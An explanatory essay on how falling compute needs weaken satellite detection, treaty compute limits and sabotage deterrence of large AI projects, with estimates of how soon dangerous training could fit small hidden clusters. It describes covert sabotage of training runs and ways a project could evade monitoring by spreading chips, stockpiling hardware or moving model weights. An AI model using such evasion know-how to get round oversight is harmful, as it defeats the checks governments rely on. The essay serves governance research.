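# How Falling Compute Requirements Affect the Detection and Deterrence of Large AI Projects

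## How deterrence and treaty proposals rely on the size of AI projects

Developers train today's most capable AI systems by running a vast number of calculations on specialised chips. These calculations gradually adjust the billions of internal numbers that determine how a system behaves. At the frontier (the most capable models at a given date, and the projects that build them), training takes tens of thousands of chips, buildings to house them and as much electricity as a town uses. Several proposals for restraining dangerous AI projects rely on this scale. Some authors expect rival states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. Others want governments to sign an agreement that caps training, and to check that everybody keeps to it. Both groups assume that a government can find a dangerous project before it succeeds, largely because such projects are big.

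Large AI projects may become harder to detect. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with fewer calculations, so a project that needs a conspicuous site this year might fit into a much smaller one in a few years. Analysts disagree about whether this will make detection unworkable, and how soon.

### Compute, efficiency and thresholds

In AI, "compute" means computing power. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations its developer used to train it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This unit is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

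Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a training method yields per unit of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If methods have become three times as efficient since that date, a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP today has used 3×10^25 FLOP of effective compute, which is how much the old methods would have needed to get the same result.

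A cluster is a set of AI chips linked closely enough to train one model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to declare the training run or a ban on it.

There are two reasons to regulate compute even though people's concern is capability. First, compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can easily copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that officials can count, track and withhold, and very few companies can make the advanced ones. Second, nobody can say with confidence what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it, so compute has to serve as a proxy for capability. It is an imperfect proxy because the capability that a given number of FLOP produces changes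 from year to year.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that aggressively pursues dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is completed. The authors think the great powers are already in this position, even if they haven't recognized it, and suggest ways to keep it stable.

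Suppose state A is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If A succeeds and keeps control of the system, it may gain weapons that leave state B at its mercy. If A loses control, the system endangers everyone, including B. B therefore has a motive to stop the project even without knowing which outcome is more likely.

Fully autonomous AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors, would raise both fears at once. Hendrycks and his colleagues call this intelligence recursion. They imagine a single AI researcher that works at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, ten years of AI development would fit into one. They want states to agree on ways to distinguish such projects from ordinary consumer chatbot services, which are not supposed to provoke anyone.

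B's possible responses form a ladder:

1. B spies on the developer's internal messages, its employees' devices and its facilities.
2. B sabotages the project covertly. Its agents might corrupt training data, degrade a training run or make chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developer may put the damage down to bad luck.
3. B attacks openly by computer, for instance by deleting code or disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply.
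4. B attacks the data centres, or the power plants that feed them, with physical weapons.
5. B widens the conflict, by striking many data centres or by threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that physical attacks would be necessary. But the threat of attack still has to be believable, so they consider whether A could hide or shield its data centres.

They say that satellites could easily observe a superintelligence project in the desert, and when discussing chip smuggling, they say the same of undeclared data centres generally. They also argue that no current defence protects an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. A could bury the data centre, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground is a hard engineering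 problem, and if A later needed ten times as many chips, it could hardly enlarge the site. B would also have years to sabotage the construction, and burial would not protect the project from hackers or disloyal staff.

Nearly all of this depends on the project being large. Satellites can pick out big buildings with big power connections. The argument against building underground concerns the world's largest supercomputer, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that smaller underground installations are much easier to cool. A physical attack requires knowing where the project is. Hacking requires at least a known target, but size matters less because a spy who reads the messages of a well-known laboratory's staff could learn of a project however few chips it used. So if projects shrink, the threat of physical attack, at the top of the escalation ladder, weakens first. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest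 that automated inspections, in which an AI system examines a site's code and reports only whether it breaks the rules, could help in a far future when AI development is less centralised or needs less compute.

### Limits by treaty

The other approach relies on a treaty instead of a threat. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) provide a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can show how to do it safely. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the restrictions on training would work roughly as follows.

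The coalition would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is deliberately lower than what developers have already used, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP.

Next, each state moves its chips to places where inspectors can monitor them. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that this literature uses as a standard unit of computing capacity; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inspectors check what the chips in declared facilities are doing, officials track new chips from the factory, and intelligence agencies look for undeclared clusters.

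The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at full speed, and about five years at a more realistic 40% of that speed. Someone who stays under the cluster limit therefore can't exceed the training limit in a useful amount of time without secretly linking several small clusters.

Barnett (2026), also writing from MIRI, names two conditions for such a regime in *The Closing Window*: advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and any model that can be trained below the threshold must be harmless. The first condition, like MAIM, depends on projects being large, though in a different way. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. They expect little trouble with the big data centres, whose locations intelligence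 agencies probably already know. For the rest, they rely on counting chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already argued for tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings, partly because they thought a state that had 5,000 chips could hide a cluster of that size.

Barnett's second condition has no direct counterpart in MAIM. If a treaty bans training above a certain amount of compute, that limit has to be set correctly and kept correct over time. MAIM doesn't need such a limit, because a state considering sabotage can judge a rival's project by whatever its spies report.

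### From operations to megawatts

How visible is a training run of a given size? Two formulas give a first answer:

chips needed = FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

power = chips needed × power per chip

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

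A run of 5×10^26 FLOP, 500 times the ceiling in the draft treaty, would need about 146,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. The draft treaty puts the chip's speed at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, each chip would perform about 396 trillion operations per second, or about 3.4×10^21 over 100 days (8.64 million seconds). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about 205 megawatts (MW).

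The least certain input is the 40% utilization rate. Scher and Thiergart use that value for training, but only as an example, because companies rarely publish the real one. At 30%, the run would need about 195,000 chips and 273 MW. The power estimate is also uncertain. Sastry and colleagues cite 10.2 kilowatts for a standard system of eight H100s, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip before networking, storage and cooling. The 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed here adds only about 10% for those, which looks low. Adding 30% would raise the total to about 242 MW. Scher and Thiergart's own estimate is lower, at roughly 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip. 205 MW is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but it could be off by perhaps a third in either direction.

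The developer also chooses how long to train. Spreading the same run over 200 days instead of 100 halves the chips and power it needs. A project that fears discovery can therefore make itself somewhat harder to detect by training more slowly, but this gives its rivals more time to find it.

A 205 MW project was enormous by the standards of early 2024. Sastry and colleagues wrote then that AI supercomputers drew up to dozens of megawatts, and cited an estimate that only about 140 data centres of any kind exceeded 100 MW. In September 2026, the largest operational AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. A 205 MW project would draw a little over a fifth as much power. It would still be a huge industrial installation, using as much electricity as nearly 190,000 American homes, but it would no longer be anywhere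 near the largest.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller runs, with the same chip, utilisation and 100 days.

| Training compute | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 146,000 | 205 MW |
| 5×10^25 FLOP | 14,600 | 20 MW |
| 5×10^24 FLOP | 1,460 | 2 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP (ceiling in the draft treaty) | 290 | 0.4 MW |

A run right at the treaty's ceiling, shown in the bottom row, needs fewer than 300 chips and less than half a megawatt, too little for a satellite analyst to notice. The draft treaty therefore relies on a coalition knowing where nearly all the chips are, down to quite small groups of them, rather than on violations being easy to see from the air. MAIM, as proposed, concerns projects at the top of the table.

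The formulas give the power of the whole project but don't account for how its chips are distributed across sites. In distributed training, a developer trains one model across clusters at separate sites. Spread over 20 sites, the 205 MW project becomes 20 installations of about 7,300 chips and 10 MW each. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres in the world have more capacity than each of these. They expect distributed training to lose some efficiency, but not enough to deter a determined state.

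### Two reasons for a project to shrink

The formulas also show that a project can get smaller in two different ways, which writers often group together. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, for instance, lists better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training together, and concludes that moving beyond the current frontier will eventually not require big data centres. On that view, deterrence slows AI development but can't stop it permanently.

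Better algorithms reduce the first number, the FLOP. Better chips do more operations per second, per dollar and per watt, but leave the FLOP unchanged. Scher and Thiergart put the yearly improvement at about 3 times for algorithms, 1.6 times for chip performance per watt and 1.3 times for performance per dollar. (The figure for algorithms is contested; Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.) At Scher and Thiergart's rates, two years of progress would reduce the 205 MW project to about 80 MW with better chips alone, about 23 MW with better algorithms alone, and about 9 MW with both. These figures assume that the project aims at the same capability throughout and can obtain the newest chips.

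For a state that looks for buildings and power lines, a 23 MW site is equally hard to find whichever kind of progress led to it.

Better chips and better algorithms affect a treaty in quite different ways. The draft by Scher and colleagues states its limits in FLOP and in H100-equivalents, so a faster chip counts as more H100s. Better chips make violators cheaper to equip and harder to spot, but a forbidden run still exceeds the limits. Better algorithms weaken the limits themselves, because a run that stays under 10^24 FLOP yields a more capable model each year. Barnett points out that the coalition then has to lower its threshold to keep dangerous models out of the monitored clusters, and that such models eventually also become trainable on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

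Some treaty proposals account for falling compute requirements. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human (2023)* proposes an international agency that could lower its limit on computation to compensate for better algorithms, and Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict the research that produces them. States that rely on sabotage have no such limit to lower, so they would have to get better at finding small projects or learn about them through informants and stolen messages, which depend less on the number of chips a project uses.

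Better chips have to be made in factories, and there are few factories to monitor, but a better algorithm can be sent by email. The FLOP requirement is therefore harder to govern than the hardware requirement, and on Scher and Thiergart's figures it also falls faster.

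## The view that dangerous projects will become too small to find

If the FLOP requirement keeps falling, governments have only a limited time in which they could stop a dangerous project by treaty or by threat. Barnett makes this case most fully. Scher and Thiergart supply much of the reasoning about hardware but are more hopeful overall. They think governments with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of agreement, though they list algorithmic progress among the main difficulties. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

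Barnett asks whether the major governments could still stop further frontier development if they decided, some years from now, that it was too dangerous. The models he worries about include those that could cause a catastrophe directly, those that could substantially help someone build such a model, and those that someone could modify to do either. This definition is broad enough to cover a model that is very good at AI research even if it could do no direct harm, and developers may need less compute for that than for a superintelligence.

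### Two ways for a compute limit to fail

Under a treaty like MIRI's draft, falling requirements cause one problem inside the monitored facilities and another outside them.

Once a dangerous model takes less compute than the threshold, a developer inside the coalition can train it in front of inspectors without breaking any rule, so the coalition has to lower the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that inspectors' methods work just as well under a lower threshold because they monitor each chip individually. Enforcement does become more expensive, because more people are then able to break the agreement.

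Lowering the threshold achieves nothing by itself outside the monitored facilities, because nobody is counting the FLOP there. The coalition would have to find smaller clusters before it could monitor them. Small sites leave weaker traces and resemble many more ordinary buildings, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement do. Barnett writes that if the trend went so far that someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer gaming GPU, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

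### How soon a project fits in a small cluster

Suppose the compute needed for some capability falls by the same factor every year. At 3x a year, a developer needs a third as much after one year and a ninth as much after two. The time until the requirement matches what a given cluster can supply is:

time in years = ln(compute needed now ÷ compute the cluster supplies) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor)

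Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024 if compute requirements fell threefold each year. This is consistent with the formula, which gives 2.1 years for a tenfold fall.

The run of 5×10^26 FLOP needed about 146,000 H100s for 100 days. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for the same time, at the same 40% utilisation, supplies about 3.4×10^24 FLOP. The requirement has to fall by a factor of 146 before the project fits on this cluster. If it falls by a factor of 3 each year, this takes ln(146) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.5 years.

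The table gives the number of years for this and other clusters. The rates span the range Barnett cites, and the two highest come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Cluster, running 100 days | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 H100s | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 H100s | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
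| 16 H100s | 8.3 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 H100 | 10.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

The 1,000-chip cluster would draw about 1.4 MW, compared with 205 MW for the original project. The 16-chip row matters because the draft treaty leaves clusters of that size unmonitored.

The same formula gives the time until the treaty's threshold becomes outdated. The example run uses 500 times the compute the threshold allows, so if requirements fall 3x a year, a developer could legally train an equally capable model after about 5.7 years. A 16-chip cluster could train one only after 8.3 years, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, which in 100 days can do more than three times as much computation as the treaty allows, could do so after 4.5 years. If a coalition missed a cluster of that size, the cluster's operators could therefore train such a model before the threshold became outdated.

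These figures assume that the hardware stays fixed. If the hidden project keeps its power use at 1.4 MW but can always get the newest chips, its computing capacity grows about 1.6x a year, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure for performance per watt. The yearly factor in the formula then becomes 3 × 1.6 = 4.8, and the wait falls from 4.5 years to 3.2. If algorithms improve 60x a year instead of 3x, newer chips shorten the wait only from 1.2 years to 1.1. A project with a fixed budget instead of a fixed power supply would wait about 3.7 years if algorithms improve 3x a year, because performance per dollar improves only about 1.3x a year.

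A hidden project could also train for longer. Doubling the run to 200 days halves the speed it needs. If compute requirements fall 3x a year, the project could then start more than seven months earlier, though training would take 100 days longer. If they fall 60x a year, it could start only two months earlier, so it would finish later than one that had waited and trained for 100 days.

The assumption of a constant rate is more doubtful. Scher and Thiergart argue that progress might speed up because developers can use a better training method in their next run, and because finding such methods is ordinary research and engineering, which AI systems may learn to do relatively early. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, safeguards that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient if AI systems that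 fully automate AI research set off a loop of ever faster software improvement. Even a modest acceleration matters. If requirements fell 3x a year for two years and 16x a year after that, the example project would fit on 1,000 chips after three years instead of 4.5.

The formula also describes catch-up progress, so it starts from a capability somebody has already reached. The 4.5 years begin when a developer first gets a given result from 5×10^26 FLOP. The formula doesn't predict when a small project could reach a capability that no large project has achieved.

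Scher and Thiergart raise a related caveat, which they call the performance effect. Better methods also help developers with a lot of compute, so those developers may still have the most capable models. If a policy concerns only the highest capabilities at a given time, governments may be able to focus on the largest users of compute. Barnett is concerned with an absolute level of danger. A model that could help kill millions of people would be dangerous even if other developers had better ones, so what matters to him is when a small cluster can produce it.

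### Why the change would be hard to reverse

Continued algorithmic progress is one of 15 developments, or pathways, that Barnett thinks could cost governments the ability to restrain AI. Some concern the control of hardware and others the training threshold, dangerous models that already exist, or politics. He rates how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
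| Difficult | Inability to track existing hardware; inability to track new hardware; distributed training; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

(Inference means running a trained model, and inference scaling means getting better results by running it for longer.)

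Barnett doesn't explain each rating, but the one for algorithmic progress is easy to understand when compared with the others. A government can admit inspectors it previously refused, and with enough political support, states could even recover chips from hidden facilities. But once thousands of researchers have read about a training method, no inspector can confirm that they have all forgotten it or deleted their notes. Restrictions on research might keep the compute requirement from falling further, but they wouldn't raise it again.

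Slowing new discoveries would also be hard. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better training data. If so, the rating might be slightly too pessimistic, because a developer can keep a dataset secret more easily than an idea that any departing employee could remember. But people can still copy a dataset, so this would help only with data that had not yet leaked.

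Barnett also marks which pathways cause or worsen others. He thinks algorithmic progress and distributed training worsen each other, as the example project illustrates. Ignoring any loss of efficiency, a developer spreading 146,000 H100s over unmonitored clusters of 16 would need more than 9,000 clusters. If better algorithms reduced the requirement a hundredfold, 92 clusters would be enough. And a developer who can link separate sites doesn't have to wait until the whole project fits into one of them.

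Untracked chips worsen both problems by giving violators more hardware to train on. Barnett observes that most AI computing capacity is still in relatively few large data centres, but these problems depend on the absolute number of chips outside them. He cites a March 2026 CNN report that prosecutors had charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. At about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy roughly 80,000 H100s, enough for 80 clusters of 1,000.

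Some of Barnett's links form a loop. Algorithmic progress may lead someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model. If that model can do AI research, restrictions on human researchers become much less effective. Algorithmic progress then continues, and the compute requirement falls further.

Barnett argues against letting development continue until shortly before the situation becomes irreversible, because nobody would recognise that moment. Researchers can't say how many untracked chips would be too many, or reliably measure whether an AI system could drive dangerous AI development on its own. They also can't predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the most important quantity in the formula, the compute needed for a dangerous model, is unknown until somebody has built one. Governments might discover only afterwards that they had passed the point of no return, so he recommends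 acting early, while the measures are less burdensome.

### Why late detection may not help

Even if governments find a project, they may find it too late, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

This is because training a model produces a file of its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. According to Barnett, the weights of the top openly available models take up about one terabyte. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, and that is few enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty.

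If inspectors find an illegal data centre a month after a training run has finished, they can seize every chip in the building, but the developer may already have sent the weights elsewhere. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and regularly save intermediate versions. Even a developer who had deleted every copy could not prove it, because nobody has solved the problem of verifying that model weights have been deleted. Barnett concludes that the coalition would have to start monitoring inference, at least by the developer, and that this might still fail if the weights had been sent elsewhere before monitoring began.

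Someone who obtains the weights can also add capabilities with less compute than a group starting from scratch. Fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model) typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For the model in the example, this would be less than 5×10^24 FLOP, which 1,460 H100s could perform in 100 days. If the compute requirement falls 3x a year, a group starting from scratch would have to wait more than four years for it to fall that far.

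However, a few chips can run only a few copies of a model, whereas the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear involves thousands of copies working at high speed. Barnett acknowledges that if inference scaling takes a lot of compute to become dangerous, it may be feasible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. Late detection is therefore most worrying if a few copies could do serious harm, for instance by helping to develop a biological weapon.

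The same difference between training and running a model sets a deadline for deterrence by sabotage. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a key assumption of such a regime is that rivals can notice dangerous progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. A missile strike on the data centre after training ends will not destroy copies of the weights held elsewhere.

Wildeford and Delaney make a broader argument against the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A state can usually detect incoming nuclear missiles in time to respond. It might not detect an AI project that a rival has concealed or distributed over many sites, and the rival might move its training elsewhere after an attack. Their argument doesn't rely on falling compute requirements, but a smaller project would be easier to conceal and distribute.

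### What the argument depends on

The rate matters most. Because the formula uses the logarithm of compute, errors in the other inputs have a fairly small effect on the result. If the true requirement for a dangerous model were ten times higher than assumed, the date would move back by 2.1 years at 3x a year and by less than seven months at 60x. Changing the rate from 3x to 60x divides every waiting time by 3.7. A government that would have several years to build an inspection system at 3x would have to finish within about a year at 60x. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates of the rate are very uncertain.

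The argument also assumes that efficiency gains help small projects as much as large ones. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training, the main phase of training, to innovations that save more as compute grows. A developer with only 1,000 chips might benefit much less from these innovations, in which case it would take longer than the table implies for the project to fit on those chips.

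Finally, the view requires that a project can be large enough to be dangerous and still small enough to be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection becomes much harder below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. They acknowledge that this number rests on a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also point out that if a coalition tracked every new chip from the factory, it would have to search only for chips that were already missing when the agreement began. A violator would then need to have stockpiled chips before the agreement and have somewhere to hide them.

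Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s. The example project would fit into a cluster of that size after about three years if the compute it needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, or after ten months if it falls by a factor of 60 each year.

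## The view that the leading projects will stay large and visible

By the time the example project fits into a cluster of 5,000 H100s, it may be far behind the frontier, because the largest developers benefit from better algorithms too. If the most capable projects are also the most dangerous, governments can keep looking for the biggest sites, even if smaller sites can repeat the projects of a few years ago.

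### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of the improvements that lower training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect, which Scher and Thiergart also cite, is that a given budget buys a better model.

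Pilz and colleagues measure budgets in dollars, so cheaper chips count as well as better algorithms, but the reasoning also works in FLOP. Suppose a small project trains with 10^24 FLOP and a large one with 10^26, and then algorithms become ten times as efficient. The small project's effective compute rises to 10^25 FLOP and the large project's to 10^27, so the large project still has a hundred times as much. The small project can now build what used to take 10^25 FLOP, which the large project could already do. The large project can now build something that nobody could build before.

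Suppose a dangerous capability would take 10^27 FLOP with the original methods, and a worse one 10^28. If requirements fall 3x a year, the large project reaches the first capability after 2.1 years and the second after 4.2. The small project reaches the first only after 6.3 years. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* illustrates the same pattern, in which the leader already has a more dangerous capability by the time a smaller company acquires a dangerous one.

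For simplicity, the model assumes that every actor spends a constant amount, everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and nobody can use anyone else's AI model. The first two assumptions probably understate the leaders' advantage. In the longer 2023 version of the paper, Pilz and colleagues note that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Smaller actors haven't increased their spending nearly as fast, and the leading companies increasingly keep their best methods secret.

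The third assumption overstates the leaders' advantage. If a developer publishes a model's weights, or a spy steals them, others get the capability without paying for the training. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, blames distillation and the evasion of export controls for how closely Chinese developers trail the frontier. It thinks stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months for the United States and its allies. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these developers.

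Sastry and colleagues apply the two effects to regulation. They acknowledge that compute becomes a somewhat weaker means of governing AI every year, but think the damage depends largely on whether relative or absolute capability matters. Matching GPT-4 takes less compute over time, while staying at the frontier takes more. As long as extra compute keeps producing better models, a few actors will probably build the best ones, and governments can regulate those actors through their chips.

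They say decentralised training could change this, although they expect it to remain enormously resource-intensive. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) similarly concludes that better ways of linking distant sites let developers arrange their chips differently but don't reduce the number they need, and that the biggest cloud companies can quickly adopt any method that proves useful.

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s, frontier training runs could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues put GPT-4 at about 2×10^25 FLOP, so such a run would take about 2×10^28 FLOP, or 40 times as much as the 205 MW example project. On H100s, it would draw about 8,200 MW for 100 days. Six years of better chips, at Scher and Thiergart's rate of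 1.6x a year for performance per watt, would reduce this to about 490 MW, which is still more than twice the power of the example project.

### Why better algorithms may increase spending on compute

The leading projects will stay large only if their funding continues. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models, many commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips, but Epoch AI argued that they were more likely to need more.

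The first reason is the performance effect. If a training run of a given size produces a better model than before, companies have more reason to pay for big runs. The effect depends on the type of improvement. Epoch AI expects DeepSeek's main innovations to work at unprecedented scales too, whereas distillation mostly makes existing capabilities cheaper.

The second reason is that when AI gets cheaper, companies may substitute it for other things, especially human labour. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is above one, they shift so much spending towards AI that its share of GDP rises even though each unit costs less. If the elasticity is below one, the share falls.

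Some people cite the Jevons paradox for this view, in which more efficient use of a resource leads people to consume more of it. Epoch AI considers the analogy weak. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total consumption, and no economic law determines whether it will raise or lower AI's total use of compute.

This view relies on the history of computing. The cost of computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006, yet spending on computers rose from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, before declining. During the recent rapid progress in AI, spending on AI compute has grown more than a thousandfold even as algorithms have become much more efficient.

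This refutes the claim that better algorithms always reduce spending. It doesn't show that better algorithms caused the increase, because investors might have spent at least as much if algorithms had improved slowly. But the growth of the biggest AI sites since early 2024, from dozens of megawatts to nearly a thousand, fits Epoch AI's prediction.

Epoch AI also describes how its prediction could fail. Once nearly everyone had a phone, better phones stopped increasing the share of income that people spent on them. Similarly, if AI stalled at roughly the level of chatbots, a method that halved the compute needed would mainly halve spending on compute. But if AI could do nearly all human work, companies might eventually spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. That would be around 60% of US GDP, compared with about 0.6% for all computing hardware when Epoch AI wrote.

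If the spending argument is right, commercial frontier projects will probably remain easy to find. But the world will also contain far more chips and data centres, which would give a small secret project more places to hide and more hardware to divert.

### The chips needed to use a model

A state doesn't gain much from a model it can't run at scale. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes training as the source of new capabilities and inference as the only way to benefit from them. A state would need a lot of chips to run the thousands of fast AI researchers involved in an intelligence recursion, even if it got the model for free.

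A leading project might also want each copy of its AI to think for longer. *TasteVal* (2026), which evaluates how well AI systems choose and interpret machine learning experiments, tested Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort and in a fourth setup that used still more inference. It scored them by a compute multiplier, which expresses better research decisions as a gain in compute efficiency. The multiplier rose with the amount of inference. Moving to the fourth setup made the system 1.38 times as compute-efficient for 53% more cost, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so that gain could be noise.

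Because inference can partly replace training, a developer could train a weaker model and run it for longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and inference compute. If the two weights were equal, a developer that used a tenth of the training compute would need ten times the inference compute to reach the same capability. The developer would hide the training run but need a larger cluster to run the model.

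The minimum size of this cluster is unclear. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that inference takes about four times as much compute as training. *AI Sovereignty* says training recently took nearly 70% of AI data centre capacity, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that the best split between training and inference is roughly even. None of these figures gives a minimum for a secret project. Much of a commercial developer's inference serves paying customers, which a secret project wouldn't have.

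The compute needed for inference is falling too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that inference efficiency improves around 10x a year. At that rate, a workforce of AI copies that needs 100,000 chips today would need 1,000 after two years, if the copies didn't get any smarter. The compute needed for training, falling 3x a year, would take 4.2 years to drop by the same factor. So the argument from use doesn't establish a permanent lower limit on the size of a dangerous project, and the limit may fall faster than the one for training.

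This view works better for projects that seek an advantage over rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that inference compute grows at least 2.5x a year. Together with the 10x gain in efficiency, that growth would let the world run 25 times as many equally capable copies each year. A state with a fixed, hidden stock of 1,000 chips would get only the 10x gain, so its AI workforce would keep shrinking relative to everyone else's. The view works less well for a terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen, because the group doesn't need a larger AI workforce than anyone else's.

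### How long small projects lag behind

For a danger like that, the relevant date is when a small project reaches the absolute level of capability that concerns Barnett. The formula for waiting times also gives the small project's lag in years, as ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency factor). The compute ratio is the training compute the large project used when it first reached the capability, divided by the compute the small project has. The table assumes the small project keeps the same hardware and benefits fully from every algorithmic improvement.

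| Compute ratio | 3x a year | 6x a year | 16x a year | 60x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 2.5 years | 1.7 years |

At a ratio of 100, the large project leads by more than four years on the slowest estimate (3x) and by about 13 months on the fastest (60x). If the small project has a fixed power supply but can always buy the newest chips, the lead falls to 2.9 years on the slowest estimate and about one year on the fastest.

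The lag grows if the large project keeps expanding. According to Pilz and colleagues, the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, or 4x a year. If the 10^26 FLOP project grew at that pace, it would use 1.6×10^27 FLOP two years from now. A project limited to 10^24 FLOP would match the resulting model 6.7 years later if compute requirements fell 3x a year, or 1.8 years later if they fell 60x a year.

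Some dangerous capabilities may not appear first in large projects. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. A single H100 at 40% utilisation could do that in three days. Similar specialised tools could help someone design a weapon. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but a government that watches only large projects would miss the exceptions.

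### Whether a hundredfold lead keeps its value

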